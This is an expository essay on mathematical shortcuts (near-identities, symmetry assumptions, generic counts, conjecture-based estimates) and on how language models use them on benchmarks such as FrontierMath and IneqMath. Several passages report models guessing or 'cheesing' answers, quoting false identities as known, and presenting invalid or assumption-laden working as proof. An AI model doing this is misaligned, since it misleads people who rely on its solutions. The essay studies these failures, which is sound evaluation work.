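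A solver who tested this sum at 50, 100 and 200 digits would see perfect agreement every time. The agreement lasts so long because e^(2π) is about 535, which puts tanh π very close to 1.

Another of the sums replaces tanh π with e^(π√163/3), which is about 640320.0000000006, and the powers of 10 with powers of 2. The fractional part doesn't affect the rounding until n reaches about 1.65 billion, so the sum matches 1,280,640 to at least half a billion digits.

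The most accurate of the seven approximates π. It sums e^(−n²/10¹⁰) over every integer n, divides the total by 100,000 and squares the result. Before squaring, this is an estimate of the area under the curve e^(−x²) using strips of width 1/100,000. The true area is √π, and for this curve the error shrinks extremely fast as the strips get narrower. The squared result agrees with π to at least 42 billion digits, but it isn't equal to π.

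Borwein and Borwein chose these sums to mislead, and Bradshaw and Vignat (2023) added five more in *Dubious Identities*. A solver is unlikely to meet one by accident, but the Borwein integrals are much simpler, and the first one that differs from π/2 still matches it to ten decimal places. In both cases, more digits can rule out an exact match, but confirming one takes an argument about the formula.

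### What language models can use

Models tested on FrontierMath can run Python, and Epoch AI supplies the libraries mpmath and sympy. Mpmath can calculate to any chosen number of digits and includes a PSLQ routine and a function, "identify", that searches for a closed form. Sympy has a similar function, "nsimplify". A model can therefore use this shortcut without programming the algorithm itself.

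Each Python call can run for at most 30 seconds. That is long enough to search a short list, but it may be too short to compute the number as accurately as this shortcut requires. To get 250 digits of the five-fold integral, Bailey and Borwein first had to reduce it to a three-fold one and then used 1,024 processors.

No public reasoning trace (the text a model writes while working) from 2025 or 2026 seems to show a model using PSLQ to identify a benchmark answer, though one could easily have gone unnoticed. *From Euler to AI* (2025) describes a fairly close case, a system in which OpenAI's GPT-4o extracts formulas for constants from published papers. The model sometimes got a formula's value wrong, for instance by leaving out a multiplier, so a separate program ran PSLQ to find the exact value. That program therefore did the recognising, and there was already good reason to expect a relation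 with a known constant.

*Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) introduced HorizonMath, a benchmark of 113 mostly unsolved problems. Many of the problems ask for the closed form of a constant. A program accepts an expression if it matches a reference value to 20 decimal places, or fewer if the reference is less precise, and if a judge finds no forbidden operations in it. The researchers call the accepted formulas strong conjectures until someone proves them.

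Two measures were meant to prevent guessing: leaving out types of problem that PSLQ can solve, and showing no more than about five significant figures of the target constant. The second measure is weak when a model can run code, because the model can compute more digits from the definition of the constant in the problem.

A solver may need only a few digits to recognise a formula. One of the solved problems asks for an integral with a value of about 1.77425, and GPT-5.4 Pro answered Γ(1/4)²/(8√π) + Γ(3/4)²/√π, where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The expression matches the reference value to 140 digits. Multiplying through by 8 gives a relation between three numbers with whole-number coefficients from −8 to 8, and there are only 17³ = 4,913 combinations of such coefficients. A solver who had already thought of those two gamma terms could have found the relation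 from the five decimals in the problem, with less than a 1% chance of an accidental match, but thinking of the terms is the difficult part. In this case the paper also derives the answer by transforming the integral step by step into known elliptic integrals, so the answer doesn't depend on the digits.

Wang and colleagues also counted answers that matched the reference value but were rejected by the judge for breaking the rules. GPT-5.4 Pro gave 43 of these and solved eight problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, gave 50 and solved ten. A benchmark that checked only the decimals would have greatly overstated what both models could do. But the rules also forbid numerical integration and root-finding, so many of the rejected answers may just recompute the number, and the counts don't show how often a model recognised a constant from its digits.

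Models can also make too little use of numerical evidence. Math Scholar's *How effective are current AI models on mathematical research problems?* (2026) describes tests in which several chatbots tried to prove formulas for infinite sums. The blog's author and two colleagues had found these formulas numerically before proving them. Several of the chatbots quoted false identities as "known" instead of giving a derivation.

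DeepSeek, for example, quoted a formula for the sum of Hₖ/(k + a)² over k = 1, 2, 3, ..., where Hₖ is 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/k. For a = 1, the formula gives about 2.91, while the sum is about 1.20. Computing the sum to two digits would have shown that the formula was wrong, but Math Scholar reports only one or two numerical checks in all the models' output.

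## Assuming that the best case is symmetric or that the situation is typical

Many problems ask for the largest or smallest value of an expression that stays the same when any two of its variables swap places. A solver who can't find a proof can set all the variables equal and compute the value. For example, if a, b and c are non-negative numbers with a + b + c = 3, setting each to 1 gives 3 for the largest value of ab + bc + ca, which is correct, although symmetry alone doesn't guarantee it.

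### Symmetric problems with asymmetric answers

The shortcut fails when each term is squared. Under the same conditions, a²b² + b²c² + c²a² also equals 3 at (1, 1, 1), but at (3/2, 3/2, 0) it equals 81/16, or just over 5.

To prove that 81/16 is the maximum, let a be the largest of the three numbers and compare the expression with a²(b + c)². Subtracting the expression from a²(b + c)² gives 2a²bc − b²c², or bc(2a² − bc), which is never negative because b and c are at most a. So the expression is at most a²(b + c)². Since a and b + c add up to 3, their product is at most 9/4, and the expression is therefore at most (9/4)², or 81/16.

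The proof uses symmetry only to name the variables. Since they are interchangeable, we can call the largest one a without assuming that all three are equal.

The blogger vEnhance (2026), in *An example of a symmetric function with an asymmetric minimum*, reports seeing the mistake repeatedly in applications to a training programme for olympiad students. The post's example is to minimise (ab − 1)² + (a − 3)² + (b − 3)² over all real a and b. Setting a = b gives a minimum of about 6.0198, at a = b = ∛3. The true minimum is 6, at (1, 2) and (2, 1).

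The post leaves the proof to the reader. If s = a + b and p = ab, the expression becomes (p − 2)² + (s − 3)² + 6, which equals 6 only when s = 3 and p = 2. Two equal numbers that add up to 3 have a product of 9/4, so the expression can't reach 6 when a = b.

Some students write down equations for the best point and then wrongly argue that symmetric equations must have symmetric solutions. Lecture notes from the University of Manchester (2020) prove that the set of critical points of a symmetric function, the points where every slope is zero, is symmetric. So if (1, 2) is a critical point, (2, 1) is too, but a critical point need not have a = b.

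### What symmetry does guarantee

In the mid-nineteenth century, Purkiss and Terquem independently noticed how often symmetric problems reach their maximum or minimum when all the variables are equal. Bunyakovsky gave an example where this fails. Waterhouse called the observation the Purkiss principle and gave a correct version of it in *Do Symmetric Problems Have Symmetric Solutions?* (1983). If the expression and the constraint are both symmetric and smooth enough, the point where the variables are equal is a local maximum or a local minimum, except in degenerate cases.

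We can see why by moving a short distance from (1, 1, 1) to (1 + x, 1 + y, 1 + z), with x + y + z = 0 so that the total stays at 3. By symmetry, the expression has the same slope k in each variable at (1, 1, 1). To first order, it therefore changes by k(x + y + z) = 0, so (1, 1, 1) is a critical point.

The second-order change is also symmetric, so it must be a multiple of x² + y² + z² plus a multiple of xy + yz + zx. When x + y + z = 0, xy + yz + zx equals −1/2 times x² + y² + z², so the change is λ(x² + y² + z²) for a single number λ. The point is a local maximum if λ is negative and a local minimum if λ is positive. If λ is zero, the case is degenerate and the second-order terms don't determine what type of point it is.

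All of these outcomes occur with a + b + c = 3:

| Expression | Value at (1, 1, 1) | λ | What (1, 1, 1) is | True maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab + bc + ca | 3 | −1/2 | The maximum | 3 |
| a² + b² + c² | 3 | 1 | The minimum | 9, at (3, 0, 0) |
| a²b² + b²c² + c²a² | 3 | 0 | Neither | 81/16 |
| a²b² + b²c² + c²a² + abc | 4 | −1/2 | A local maximum only | 81/16 |

In the third row, the value rises to about 3.013 at (1.1, 1.1, 0.8) and falls to about 2.989 at (0.9, 0.9, 1.2). *A Note on Extrema of Linear Combinations of Elementary Symmetric Functions* (2011) gives another degenerate example, ab + bc + ca − abc. At (1 + t, 1 + t, 1 − 2t) it equals 2 + 2t³, which is 2 at the symmetric point (t = 0), more than 2 when t is positive, and less than 2 when t is negative.

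The last row is the most likely to mislead a solver who checks answers numerically. Any change of up to 0.2 in each variable that keeps the total at 3 lowers the value, so every nearby test supports the answer 4. The earlier proof still gives 81/16 as the maximum, because a is at least 1, which keeps abc small enough for the same bound to hold.

The guarantee depends on the kind of symmetry. In its general version, given by Słomczyński and Szymusiak (2014) in *Highly symmetric POVMs and their informational power*, the symmetries fixing the point must mix all the directions around it. For three variables with a fixed total, symmetry under cyclic shifts of the variables is enough. A cyclic shift rotates the plane of possible points by a third of a turn, and *The topology of the amoeba map and maximal volume* (2026) proves that a function with this symmetry curves equally in every direction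 at the fixed point.

In vEnhance's problem, nothing fixes the total, so the points with a = b form a line. Swapping a and b keeps each point on this line fixed and doesn't mix the direction along the line with the direction that moves a and b apart. The lowest point on the line is still a critical point of the whole function, by a principle that *Bifurcation analysis in a frustrated nematic cell* (2013) proves in a general form. But it is a saddle point, because the value rises in the first direction and falls in the second.

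Sometimes the answer is not among the critical points that symmetry guarantees. Słomczyński and Szymusiak describe the problem of choosing the quantum state that makes a measurement's outcome least uncertain. The measurement corresponds to four points that form a rectangle on a sphere, and its symmetry guarantees six critical points. If the rectangle's diagonals cross at less than about 67°, two of those six are the best states. If they cross at between about 67° and 113° and the rectangle is not a square, the best states are four points outside those six.

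### When equal variables are enough

The shortcut becomes a proof if the solver also shows that the expression is concave, meaning that its value at the average of several points is at least the average of its values at those points. A symmetric expression has the same value at (a, b, c), (b, c, a) and (c, a, b), and when a + b + c = 3, the average of these points is (1, 1, 1). The value at (1, 1, 1) is therefore at least as large as the value at any allowed (a, b, c). For a minimum, the expression must be convex instead, which reverses the inequality. In both cases, the average of any allowed points must also be allowed.

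This is why the shortcut worked for ab + bc + ca. When a + b + c = 3, that expression equals (9 − a² − b² − c²)/2, which is concave. A marker who sees "by symmetry, a = b = c" can look for an argument like this one, or another proof that equal variables give the best possible value.

A weaker rule sometimes holds when concavity fails. Art of Problem Solving, a website about competition mathematics, gives one for sums of the form f(x₁) + f(x₂) + ... + f(xₙ), where the real numbers x₁, ..., xₙ have a fixed total and f has exactly one inflection point. At any maximum or minimum, at least n − 1 of the numbers must be equal, but all n need not be. For three numbers with a total of 3, the solver therefore has to examine every point (x, x, 3 − 2x), not just (1, 1, 1).

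### Counting as if nothing special happens

A related shortcut is to assume that a situation is generic, meaning that no special coincidence affects the answer. In the chord problem, for example, six points usually give 31 regions, but not when they are equally spaced, so the most symmetric drawing is atypical.

The best-known failure is Steiner's count of conics, the curves that include circles, ellipses, parabolas and hyperbolas. In 1848, he asked how many conics touch five given ones and answered 7,776. The correct number is 3,264, counting complex solutions as well as real ones.

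Steiner's number comes from a natural calculation. The equation of a conic, Ax² + Bxy + Cy² + Dx + Ey + F = 0, has six coefficients, but multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change the curve, so there are five unknown ratios. Requiring the conic to touch a given conic puts one condition on these ratios. Writing the points of the given conic in terms of one parameter t and substituting them into the equation gives a polynomial of degree 4 in t, whose four roots correspond to the places where the two curves meet. The curves touch when two of these roots coincide, which happens when the discriminant, an expression in the polynomial's coefficients, is zero. The discriminant of a quadratic, b² − 4ac, has degree 2 in the coefficients, and the discriminant of a polynomial of degree 4 has degree 6.

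Five equations of degree 6 in five unknowns typically have 6⁵ = 7,776 solutions, but these five are not typical. The coefficients can also describe a double line, (px + qy + r)² = 0. Substituting the points of any given conic into this equation produces a perfect square, so its roots coincide in pairs. Every double line therefore satisfies all five equations, even though it isn't a genuine conic touching the five given ones. This is true for any five conics, so choosing them at random doesn't exclude the double lines.

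Simpler counts show where the calculation goes wrong. Suppose a conic must pass through 5 − k given points and touch either k given lines or k given conics. Passing through a point gives an equation of degree 1, and touching a line gives one of degree 2.

| k | Touching k lines: predicted | Correct | Touching k conics: predicted | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
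| 2 | 4 | 4 | 36 | 36 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 216 | 184 |
| 4 | 16 | 2 | 1,296 | 816 |
| 5 | 32 | 1 | 7,776 | 3,264 |

The predictions hold when the conic must pass through at least three points, because no line passes through three points in general position. With two points or fewer, the predicted numbers also include double lines. The correct numbers for lines read the same in both directions because swapping points and lines turns each problem in the column into another one.

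Chasles found that, for counting purposes, the condition "touch a conic" can be replaced by twice "pass through a point" plus twice "touch a line". Expanding the product of five such conditions, with the correct numbers for lines, gives 2⁵ × (1 + 5×2 + 10×4 + 10×4 + 5×2 + 1) = 32 × 102 = 3,264. With the predicted numbers for lines, the same expansion gives 32 × 243 = 7,776, which is Steiner's answer.

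Steiner later realised that his number was wrong. De Jonquières found the correct one in about 1859 but didn't publish it because of Steiner's reputation. A solver who tested the powers of 6 on the cases with one and two given conics would have found them correct.

### Models that set variables equal or test a few values

Language models also make the symmetry mistake. vEnhance complains that they do so with "rage-inducing frequency", though this is one person's impression and isn't based on a count. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu et al., 2025) gives several examples of the mistake from IneqMath, the paper's benchmark of olympiad-level inequalities.

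In one benchmark problem, five positive numbers add up to 5, and the task is to find the smallest upper bound for abc + bcd + cde + dea + eab. The solution from OpenAI's o4-mini uses the fact that moving every variable one place along leaves the sum unchanged to conclude that the numbers must all be equal at the maximum, which gives 5. The answer is right, but the argument is invalid. The same argument would also give 5 for ab + bc + cd + de + ea, but that sum is about 5.56 when a = b = 2 and the other three numbers are 1/3. The benchmark's proof uses the symmetry only to assume that e is the smallest number, and then derives the bound.

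In another solution, the model looked for the largest C for which (a² + 1)(b² + 1)(c² + 1) ≥ (ab + bc + ca − abc)² + C × abc holds for all non-negative a, b and c. It set all three variables to t, minimised the resulting function of t by calculus and answered 4. The calculus is sound, but as Sheng and colleagues point out, it covers only the cases where the three variables are equal.

In a third example, the task is to find the smallest upper bound for x(x − y)(z − x) when all three numbers lie between 0 and 1. Swapping y and z leaves this expression unchanged, and the solution assumed "without loss of generality" that both equal 1. The expression is then −x(x − 1)², which is never positive. The solution found a maximum of 0 and a minimum of −4/27, then answered 4/27. That is the correct bound, reached at x = 2/3, y = 0 and z = 1, but the solution's working supports 0. Sheng and colleagues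 object to the assumption about y and z. Dropping the minus sign was a second error, which happened to make the final answer correct.

Other solutions tested a few values and treated them as typical. In one problem, a, b and c are positive numbers that add up to 3, and the task is to compare a²/(a + 2b³) + b²/(b + 2c³) + c²/(c + 2a³) with 1. OpenAI's o3-mini found that the sum is 1 at (1, 1, 1) and about 2.77 at (2.5, 0.4, 0.1), and correctly answered "≥". GPT-4.1 solved a similar problem in the same way.

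The multiple-choice format makes this easy. The options are ≤, ≥, =, <, > and "none of the above". Equality at one point rules out < and >, and a larger value at another point rules out = and ≤. That leaves ≥ and "none of the above", and a solver who expects a neat answer will choose ≥.

Models can also make simple arithmetic errors when testing values. On another problem, GPT-4o mini computed 9/16 for an expression at (2, 1, 0) and 5/16 at (0, 1, 2). It compared both with 1/3 and concluded that neither side was always larger. The expression is symmetric, so swapping a and c can't change its value, and checking for this could have shown that at least one result was wrong.

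The shortcut scores well largely because problem setters tend to prefer inequalities with a tidy best case, and the tidiest is when all the variables are equal. In all five of the IneqMath problems that Sheng and colleagues use to illustrate models' failed solutions, the two sides are equal, or the bound is reached, when all the variables are equal, though this is a small, hand-picked sample. vEnhance also found it "surprisingly tricky" to design a simple counterexample with nice numbers. A model that always sets the variables equal may therefore be right on most of the symmetric problems it is given, including the equilateral triangle that Mang and colleagues describe.

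## Relying on unproved conjectures and probabilistic estimates

A solver can also get past a hard step by using a statement that mathematicians believe but haven't proved. This happens in three ways.

- The solver names a conjecture and derives the answer from it. The working then proves a weaker statement: if the conjecture is true, this is the answer.
- The solver does the same without mentioning the conjecture. The answer and the score are the same, but a reader may take the argument for a complete proof.
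- The solver treats a fixed object, such as the list of primes, as if it were random, and calculates what would happen on average.

A language model can get an exact number by assuming an unproved conjecture, whether or not it states the assumption. A probabilistic model of the mathematical objects can give an exact value for a limit, such as the proportion of an infinite family that has some property, but it gives only an estimate for a finite count.

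### Twin primes below one million

Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. There are 8,169 such pairs below one million, and a probabilistic model of the primes can estimate this number without finding any of the pairs.

Near a large number x, about one in every log x whole numbers is prime, where log is the natural logarithm. Near one million, that is about one in 14. If n and n + 2 were prime independently of each other, the probability that both are prime would be about 1/(log n)². The number of such pairs up to one million would then be about 6,247, the area under the curve 1/(log x)² from 2 to one million. This estimate is 24% too low.

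*An Amazing Prime Heuristic* (Caldwell, 2021) corrects this estimate one small prime at a time. Two unrelated numbers are both odd a quarter of the time, but n and n + 2 are both odd half the time, so the estimate needs a factor of 2. The probability that neither of two unrelated numbers is a multiple of 3 is 4/9. For n and n + 2 it is 1/3, because n must leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, so the estimate also needs a factor of 3/4.

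For any odd prime p, the factor is (1 − 2/p)/(1 − 1/p)², which is 15/16 for 5 and 35/36 for 7. The running product starts 2, 1.5, 1.406, 1.367 and converges to 1.3203. Multiplying 6,247 by 1.3203 gives 8,248, which is 79 pairs too many.

Hardy and Littlewood conjectured that the percentage error of this corrected estimate shrinks to zero as the range grows. If they are right, so does the percentage error of a cruder version that uses the density at the top of the range for the whole range.

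| Estimate for pairs below one million | Pairs | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Independence, density at one million throughout | 5,239 | −36% |
| Independence, density varying with n | 6,247 | −24% |
| Hardy–Littlewood, density at one million throughout | 6,917 | −15% |
| Hardy–Littlewood, density varying with n | 8,248 | +1% |

The correction also predicts that primes 6 apart are twice as common as twin primes, since n and n + 6 leave the same remainder when divided by 3. Caldwell counts 16,386 such pairs below one million, 2.006 times the number of twin prime pairs.

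The Hardy–Littlewood estimate of the number of twin prime pairs below 10¹⁵ is off by about 750,000 out of 1.18 trillion. It would therefore pass on a problem requiring six significant figures but fail on one requiring the exact count. Ren and colleagues accept numerical answers within 5% of the reference value, so 8,248 would pass and 6,247 would not.

*On the Twin Prime Conjecture* (2019) calls the numerical evidence for the formula about as strong as anyone could hope for. But nobody has even proved that there are infinitely many twin primes.

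### Cramér's model and Maier's theorem

In 1936, Cramér proposed a random model of the primes in which each whole number n from 3 onwards is "prime" with probability 1/log n, independently of the others. *Large prime gaps and probabilistic models* (Banks, Ford and Tao, 2019) explains where the model succeeds and fails. It closely approximates the number of primes up to x. It also predicts that the largest gap between primes up to x is about (log x)², and in tables up to 10¹⁸ the largest gap reaches about 92% of that.

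Cramér's model ignores divisibility, so it also predicts infinitely many cases where n and n + 1 are both prime, although one of them is always even. Granville corrected this by first removing every number with a small prime factor and then raising the probability for the numbers that remain. His version agrees with the Hardy–Littlewood formula and raises the predicted largest gap to at least about 1.12 × (log x)². Existing tables can't settle which gap prediction is right.

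The effect of small primes does not always average out over a longer interval. The interval from x to x + (log x)³ contains about 12.2 million numbers when x is near 10¹⁰⁰, and Cramér's model predicts that about 53,000 of them are prime. The model also predicts that the ratio of the true count to the predicted count approaches 1 as x grows. Maier disproved this in 1985 by showing that the true count exceeds the prediction by at least some fixed percentage for infinitely many x, and falls short by at least some fixed percentage for infinitely many others.

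The cause is again divisibility. Removing the multiples of small primes leaves more numbers in some intervals than in others, and Maier proved that this imbalance persists in some intervals.

*Faster enumeration of primes* (2026) notes that the deviations Maier constructed are extremely small. Selberg showed, assuming the Riemann hypothesis, that the probabilistic model's prediction is right for almost all x. A solver can therefore use the model to estimate the number of primes in a typical interval, but not to make a claim about every interval.

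*Primes in short intervals* gives evidence that the model also overestimates the variance of the counts, by a factor of two for intervals of length √N among numbers up to N.

### Class groups as random groups

Whole numbers factorise into primes in only one way, but this can fail in larger number systems. Among numbers of the form a + b√−5, where a and b are integers, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these factors splits further. The class group is a finite group that measures this failure. Its size, the class number, is 1 when factorisation is unique.

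Every imaginary quadratic field, a number system made by combining the fractions with the square root of a negative number, has a whole number called its class number. If class numbers behaved like random whole numbers, a third of them would be divisible by 3, but Cohen and Lenstra observed about 43%.

In 1983, Cohen and Lenstra proposed an explanation for how often 3 divides the class number, which Ellenberg (2026) describes in *Recent Progress around Cohen-Lenstra Heuristics*. They treated the part of the class group responsible for factors of 3 as a random group, with the probability of each possible group inversely proportional to its number of symmetries (rearrangements of its elements that preserve its structure). The probability that 3 does not divide the class number is then (1 − 1/3)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/27)..., or about 0.56. About 44% of class numbers should therefore be divisible by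 3, close to the observed 43%.

The heuristics also predict that the odd part of the class group, its largest subgroup with an odd number of elements, is cyclic (generated by a single element) in 97.7575% of fields. Mosunov and Jacobson (2015) tested this prediction on 334 billion fields in *Unconditional Class Group Tabulation of Imaginary Quadratic Fields to |Δ| < 2^40* and found that the odd part was cyclic in 97.8564% of them.

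The relative error is much larger for the non-cyclic cases, which a problem might ask about. The heuristics predict a limit of 2.2425%, but the share in the data is 2.1436%, so using the limit as an estimate for this range overcounts these fields by about 330 million. The observed share was 2.0940% over a range about a tenth as large and is still rising, so the gap is compatible with the conjecture.

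A solver who cites the heuristics also has to use the right version. For real quadratic fields, which are built from the square root of a positive number, the formula above would again give a 44% chance that 3 divides the class number. Cohen and Lenstra saw that this didn't match the data, so they adopted a version for those fields that gives about 16%.

Cohen and Martinet extended the heuristics to other families of fields in 1987, and Bartel and Lenstra later found counterexamples to the original statement. When fields are listed in the usual order, by discriminant (a whole number attached to each field), a fixed share of them can contain the same smaller field, whose peculiarities then distort the average. Ellenberg reports that current versions use a different order. A proof of the general conjecture still seems far off.

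### What a result under the Riemann hypothesis states

The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. The generalised Riemann hypothesis (GRH) extends this to a family of related functions. Mathematicians use both to bound how far primes can deviate from their expected distribution. For the largest gap between primes up to x, Banks and colleagues give a proved upper bound of a constant times x^0.525. Under the Riemann hypothesis, the bound is a constant times √x log x, which is smaller once x is large enough. Cramér's estimate of (log x)² is far smaller than either, but it comes from the random model and doesn't follow from the Riemann hypothesis.

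For about a third of the fields in Mosunov and Jacobson's computation, the program builds a subgroup of the class group and needs a way to tell when it has found the whole group. Under the hypothesis, a formula gives a number h* such that the class number lies between h* and 2h*. The class number is also a multiple of the size of any subgroup. Once the subgroup has more than h* elements, any larger multiple of its size would exceed 2h*, so the subgroup must be the whole group.

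If the program returns 12, it has therefore proved that the class number is a multiple of 12, but the proof that it is exactly 12 depends on the hypothesis.

Mosunov and Jacobson removed the need to assume the hypothesis by using a proved identity, the Eichler–Selberg trace formula, to calculate the total of many class numbers independently. A program that stops early can only return numbers that are too small, so errors can't cancel in the total. The check confirmed about 111 billion class numbers computed under the hypothesis.

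This is one reason mathematicians usually trust such computations. Another is that Weil proved an analogous hypothesis for curves over finite fields in the 1940s. Ordinary mistakes may be a greater risk than a false hypothesis. An earlier table lists about 603 million non-cyclic cases in a range where Mosunov and Jacobson count 637 million. The earlier project had also used the trace formula, so a false hypothesis is unlikely to explain the discrepancy.

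Sometimes a solver needs GRH only to find an answer and can check that answer without any unproved assumption. A number is a primitive root modulo a prime p if its powers leave every remainder from 1 to p − 1 when divided by p. The American Institute of Mathematics lists an open problem that asks for a fast deterministic algorithm for finding primitive roots without assuming GRH. If GRH were false, an algorithm that relies on it might fail to find a root, but anyone who knew the prime factors of p − 1 could still test whatever it returned.

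### When "probably true" is good enough

An answer derived from the generalized Riemann hypothesis (GRH) is at least as likely to be right as GRH is to be true, provided that GRH covers the exact case in question and the rest of the working is correct. This can hold when the answer is a single class number, for example. If GRH is very probably true, such an answer is very probably right. A correct answer reached this way is still unjustified if the solver presents it as proved.

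The argument fails when the conjecture describes only a limit and the problem concerns a finite case. Suppose the problem is to count the sequences of five primes that increase in steps of 6. Any five numbers spaced 6 apart include a multiple of 5, so the correction factor for 5 is zero and the Hardy–Littlewood method predicts no such sequences. Caldwell's table gives zero for both the predicted and the actual number with a first term below a billion. But the correct answer is 1, because the multiple of 5 can be 5 itself, as in the sequence 5, 11, 17, 23, 29.

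Probabilistic estimates also fail when the solver misses a local condition, a restriction from divisibility by a particular prime. For example, 3ⁿ − 1 is always even, so the only prime of this form is 2. An estimate that ignores this gives 3ⁿ − 1 a probability of 1/log(3ⁿ − 1) of being prime. The sum of these probabilities over n = 1, 2, 3, ... is infinite, which wrongly suggests infinitely many such primes.

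In 1967, Hooley proved, assuming the generalized Riemann hypothesis, that 2 is a primitive root for about 37.4% of primes. A simple probabilistic argument gives the same number. Each prime q has a 1/(q(q − 1)) chance of ruling out 2 as a primitive root of a random prime, and multiplying together the chances that each q does not rule it out gives 37.4%.

This argument fails for 5 in place of 2. The prime 2 rules out 5 when 5 is a square modulo p, which happens half the time. The prime 5 can rule it out only when p leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 5, but 5 is then always a square modulo p, so the prime 2 has already ruled it out. The chance that neither prime rules out 5 is therefore 1/2, not 1/2 × 19/20. Under GRH, the correct proportion is 20/19 times 37.4%, or about 39.4%. A solver who answered "assuming GRH, 37.4%" would have cited a plausible conjecture and still given the wrong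 answer.

Even a false conjecture can give correct answers in practice. Hardy and Littlewood also conjectured that no run of k consecutive numbers after the first k contains more primes than the first k numbers. In 1972, Hensley and Richards proved that this conflicts with Hardy and Littlewood's conjecture about patterns of primes, which generalises the one about twin primes. Forbes later found a pattern of 4,954 numbers, spanning 48,098, that no small prime rules out. If the pattern conjecture is true, this pattern occurs infinitely often with all 4,954 numbers prime, but there are fewer than 4,954 primes up to 48,098.

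Of the two conjectures, most mathematicians think the one about runs is false. But Hensley and Richards suspected that nobody would ever compute a counterexample, so a solver who applied this conjecture to any run a problem could specify would probably be right.

### Hidden assumptions in benchmark answers

A sample problem in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath problems* shows how easily an unstated assumption of the generalized Riemann hypothesis (GRH) can go unnoticed. The problem essentially asks for the proportion of primes p for which the order of 2 modulo p is larger than the order of 3, to seven decimal places. The order of a number modulo p is the smallest positive exponent for which the number raised to that exponent leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. Mathematicians can find this proportion only by assuming GRH.

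The problem therefore uses orders modified by a cutoff x. For each x, only finitely many conditions affect the proportion, so its value doesn't depend on GRH. As x grows, the proportion approaches the value that GRH gives for the unmodified problem. A model that ignored the modification and assumed GRH without stating it would reach the same digits and get full credit.

*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the problem nonsense as stated. The wording does contain an error, because it divides the size of an infinite set of primes by the number of primes up to x. Counting only primes up to x in both places would fix the formula. But the modification changes an order only if p − 1 has a prime factor above x, so it would then have no effect, and the answer would depend on GRH after all.

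In some published solutions, the model states that it is guessing. Ren and colleagues quote one model that wrote "I will bet on a small solution I missed" before proposing and checking a candidate. In the o3-mini-high case, the model used its own conjecture. Neither solution involved a named conjecture. Ren and colleagues' classification has no separate category for unproved conjectures, so their figures don't show how often models rely on them. Such solutions would probably fall into the classification's residual category, which includes decisive results asserted without support.

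In the Lean proofs that *FrontierMath Erdős* requires, a solver can use an unproved conjecture only by declaring it as an assumption.

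## What experts found when they read models' working

Someone who knows the subject has to read the model's working to tell whether a correct answer has a sound argument behind it. For research-level problems, few people can do this, so most of the evidence comes from small groups of mathematicians reading a few solutions each, often to problems they wrote themselves.

Soon after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, Elliot Glazer, a mathematician at Epoch AI, described the FrontierMath problems that models had solved by then. Second Thoughts' *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back* quotes him as saying that about 40% were in Tier 1, the easiest, 50% in Tier 2 and 10% in Tier 3. He attributed most of the Tier 3 solutions, and many of the Tier 2 ones, to "heuristic shortcuts rather than genuine mathematical understanding".

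This remark is hard to quantify. "Most" of 10% is anything above 5%, and "many" of 50% could be a fifth or nearly all of it, so shortcuts might have accounted for anywhere from 15% to more than half of the solved problems. The blog's author asked Glazer what he meant by heuristic shortcuts but had no reply when the post appeared.

### Twenty-nine traces from o3-mini-high

Glazer later took part in a closer study, which Ho and colleagues reported in June 2025. Fourteen mathematicians read 29 reasoning traces from o3-mini-high, OpenAI's o3-mini model on its high-effort setting. OpenAI supplied the raw traces, which outsiders rarely see, from the model's attempts at FrontierMath problems. Thirteen of the traces ended in the correct answer.

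For those 13, the mathematicians rated from 1 to 5 how far the model had avoided "cheesing", or guessing in place of the intended reasoning. More than half of the ratings were 5, meaning no cheesing at all, and Ho and colleagues report cheesing in "a substantial minority" of the correct answers.

If each trace had one rating, at most six of the 13 answers (46%) involved cheesing. Even in a random sample, six out of 13 would be consistent with an underlying rate anywhere from about 19% to 75%. This sample wasn't random, because OpenAI ran the model on a subset of the problems, using its own software, and Epoch AI did not have all the traces.

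In one of the 13 correct answers, the case mentioned earlier, the model relied on a correct conjecture without trying to prove it, although the intended solution included the proof. The reviewers saw this as a habit. One called the model a "vibes-based inductive reasoner" that was good at finding experiments that took little effort, and another said it used imprecise language and neglected corner cases. Lack of knowledge was seldom the obstacle. On about 66% of the traces, the mathematicians gave the model at least 3 out of 5 for drawing on relevant results, and it could often find the right theorem even when the problem's author had deliberately hidden the connection. However, about 75% of the traces contained hallucinations, often misremembered terms or formulas.

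Good working also earned no credit when the final answer was wrong. On a problem about partitions (ways of writing a whole number as a sum), the model had a way to compute a series of values and only had to add them up. It didn't, so its answer was wrong. The reviewers judged about 18% of the wrong solutions to be very close to correct.

The count of 13 correct answers also depends on the benchmark being right. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of its problems, and some of the 29 traces may have involved those problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records a case from January 2026 in which a faulty grading program marked GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 wrong on a problem they had solved.

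### Turbo the snail

Epoch AI found a clearer gap between answer and argument when it gave Google's Deep Think a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Turbo the snail has to cross a board with 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns from top to bottom, moving between neighbouring cells. Every row except the first and last contains exactly one hidden monster, and no column has more than one. If Turbo meets a monster, he starts again from the top, but he remembers what he has seen. The task is to find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees he reaches the last row.

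The answer is 3, which seems far too small for a board with 2,022 monsters. Two attempts are not enough, because the first cell Turbo enters in row 2 could contain a monster, and so could the first cell he enters in row 3 on the next attempt.

To succeed in three attempts, Turbo spends the first walking along row 2 until he finds its monster. Suppose the monster is not at either end of the row. Every cell below it in the same column is safe. Turbo can reach the cell directly below the monster by going down the column to its left to row 3 and stepping right, or by going down the column to its right and stepping left. Row 3 has only one monster, so at least one of these routes is clear, and he has two attempts left to try both.

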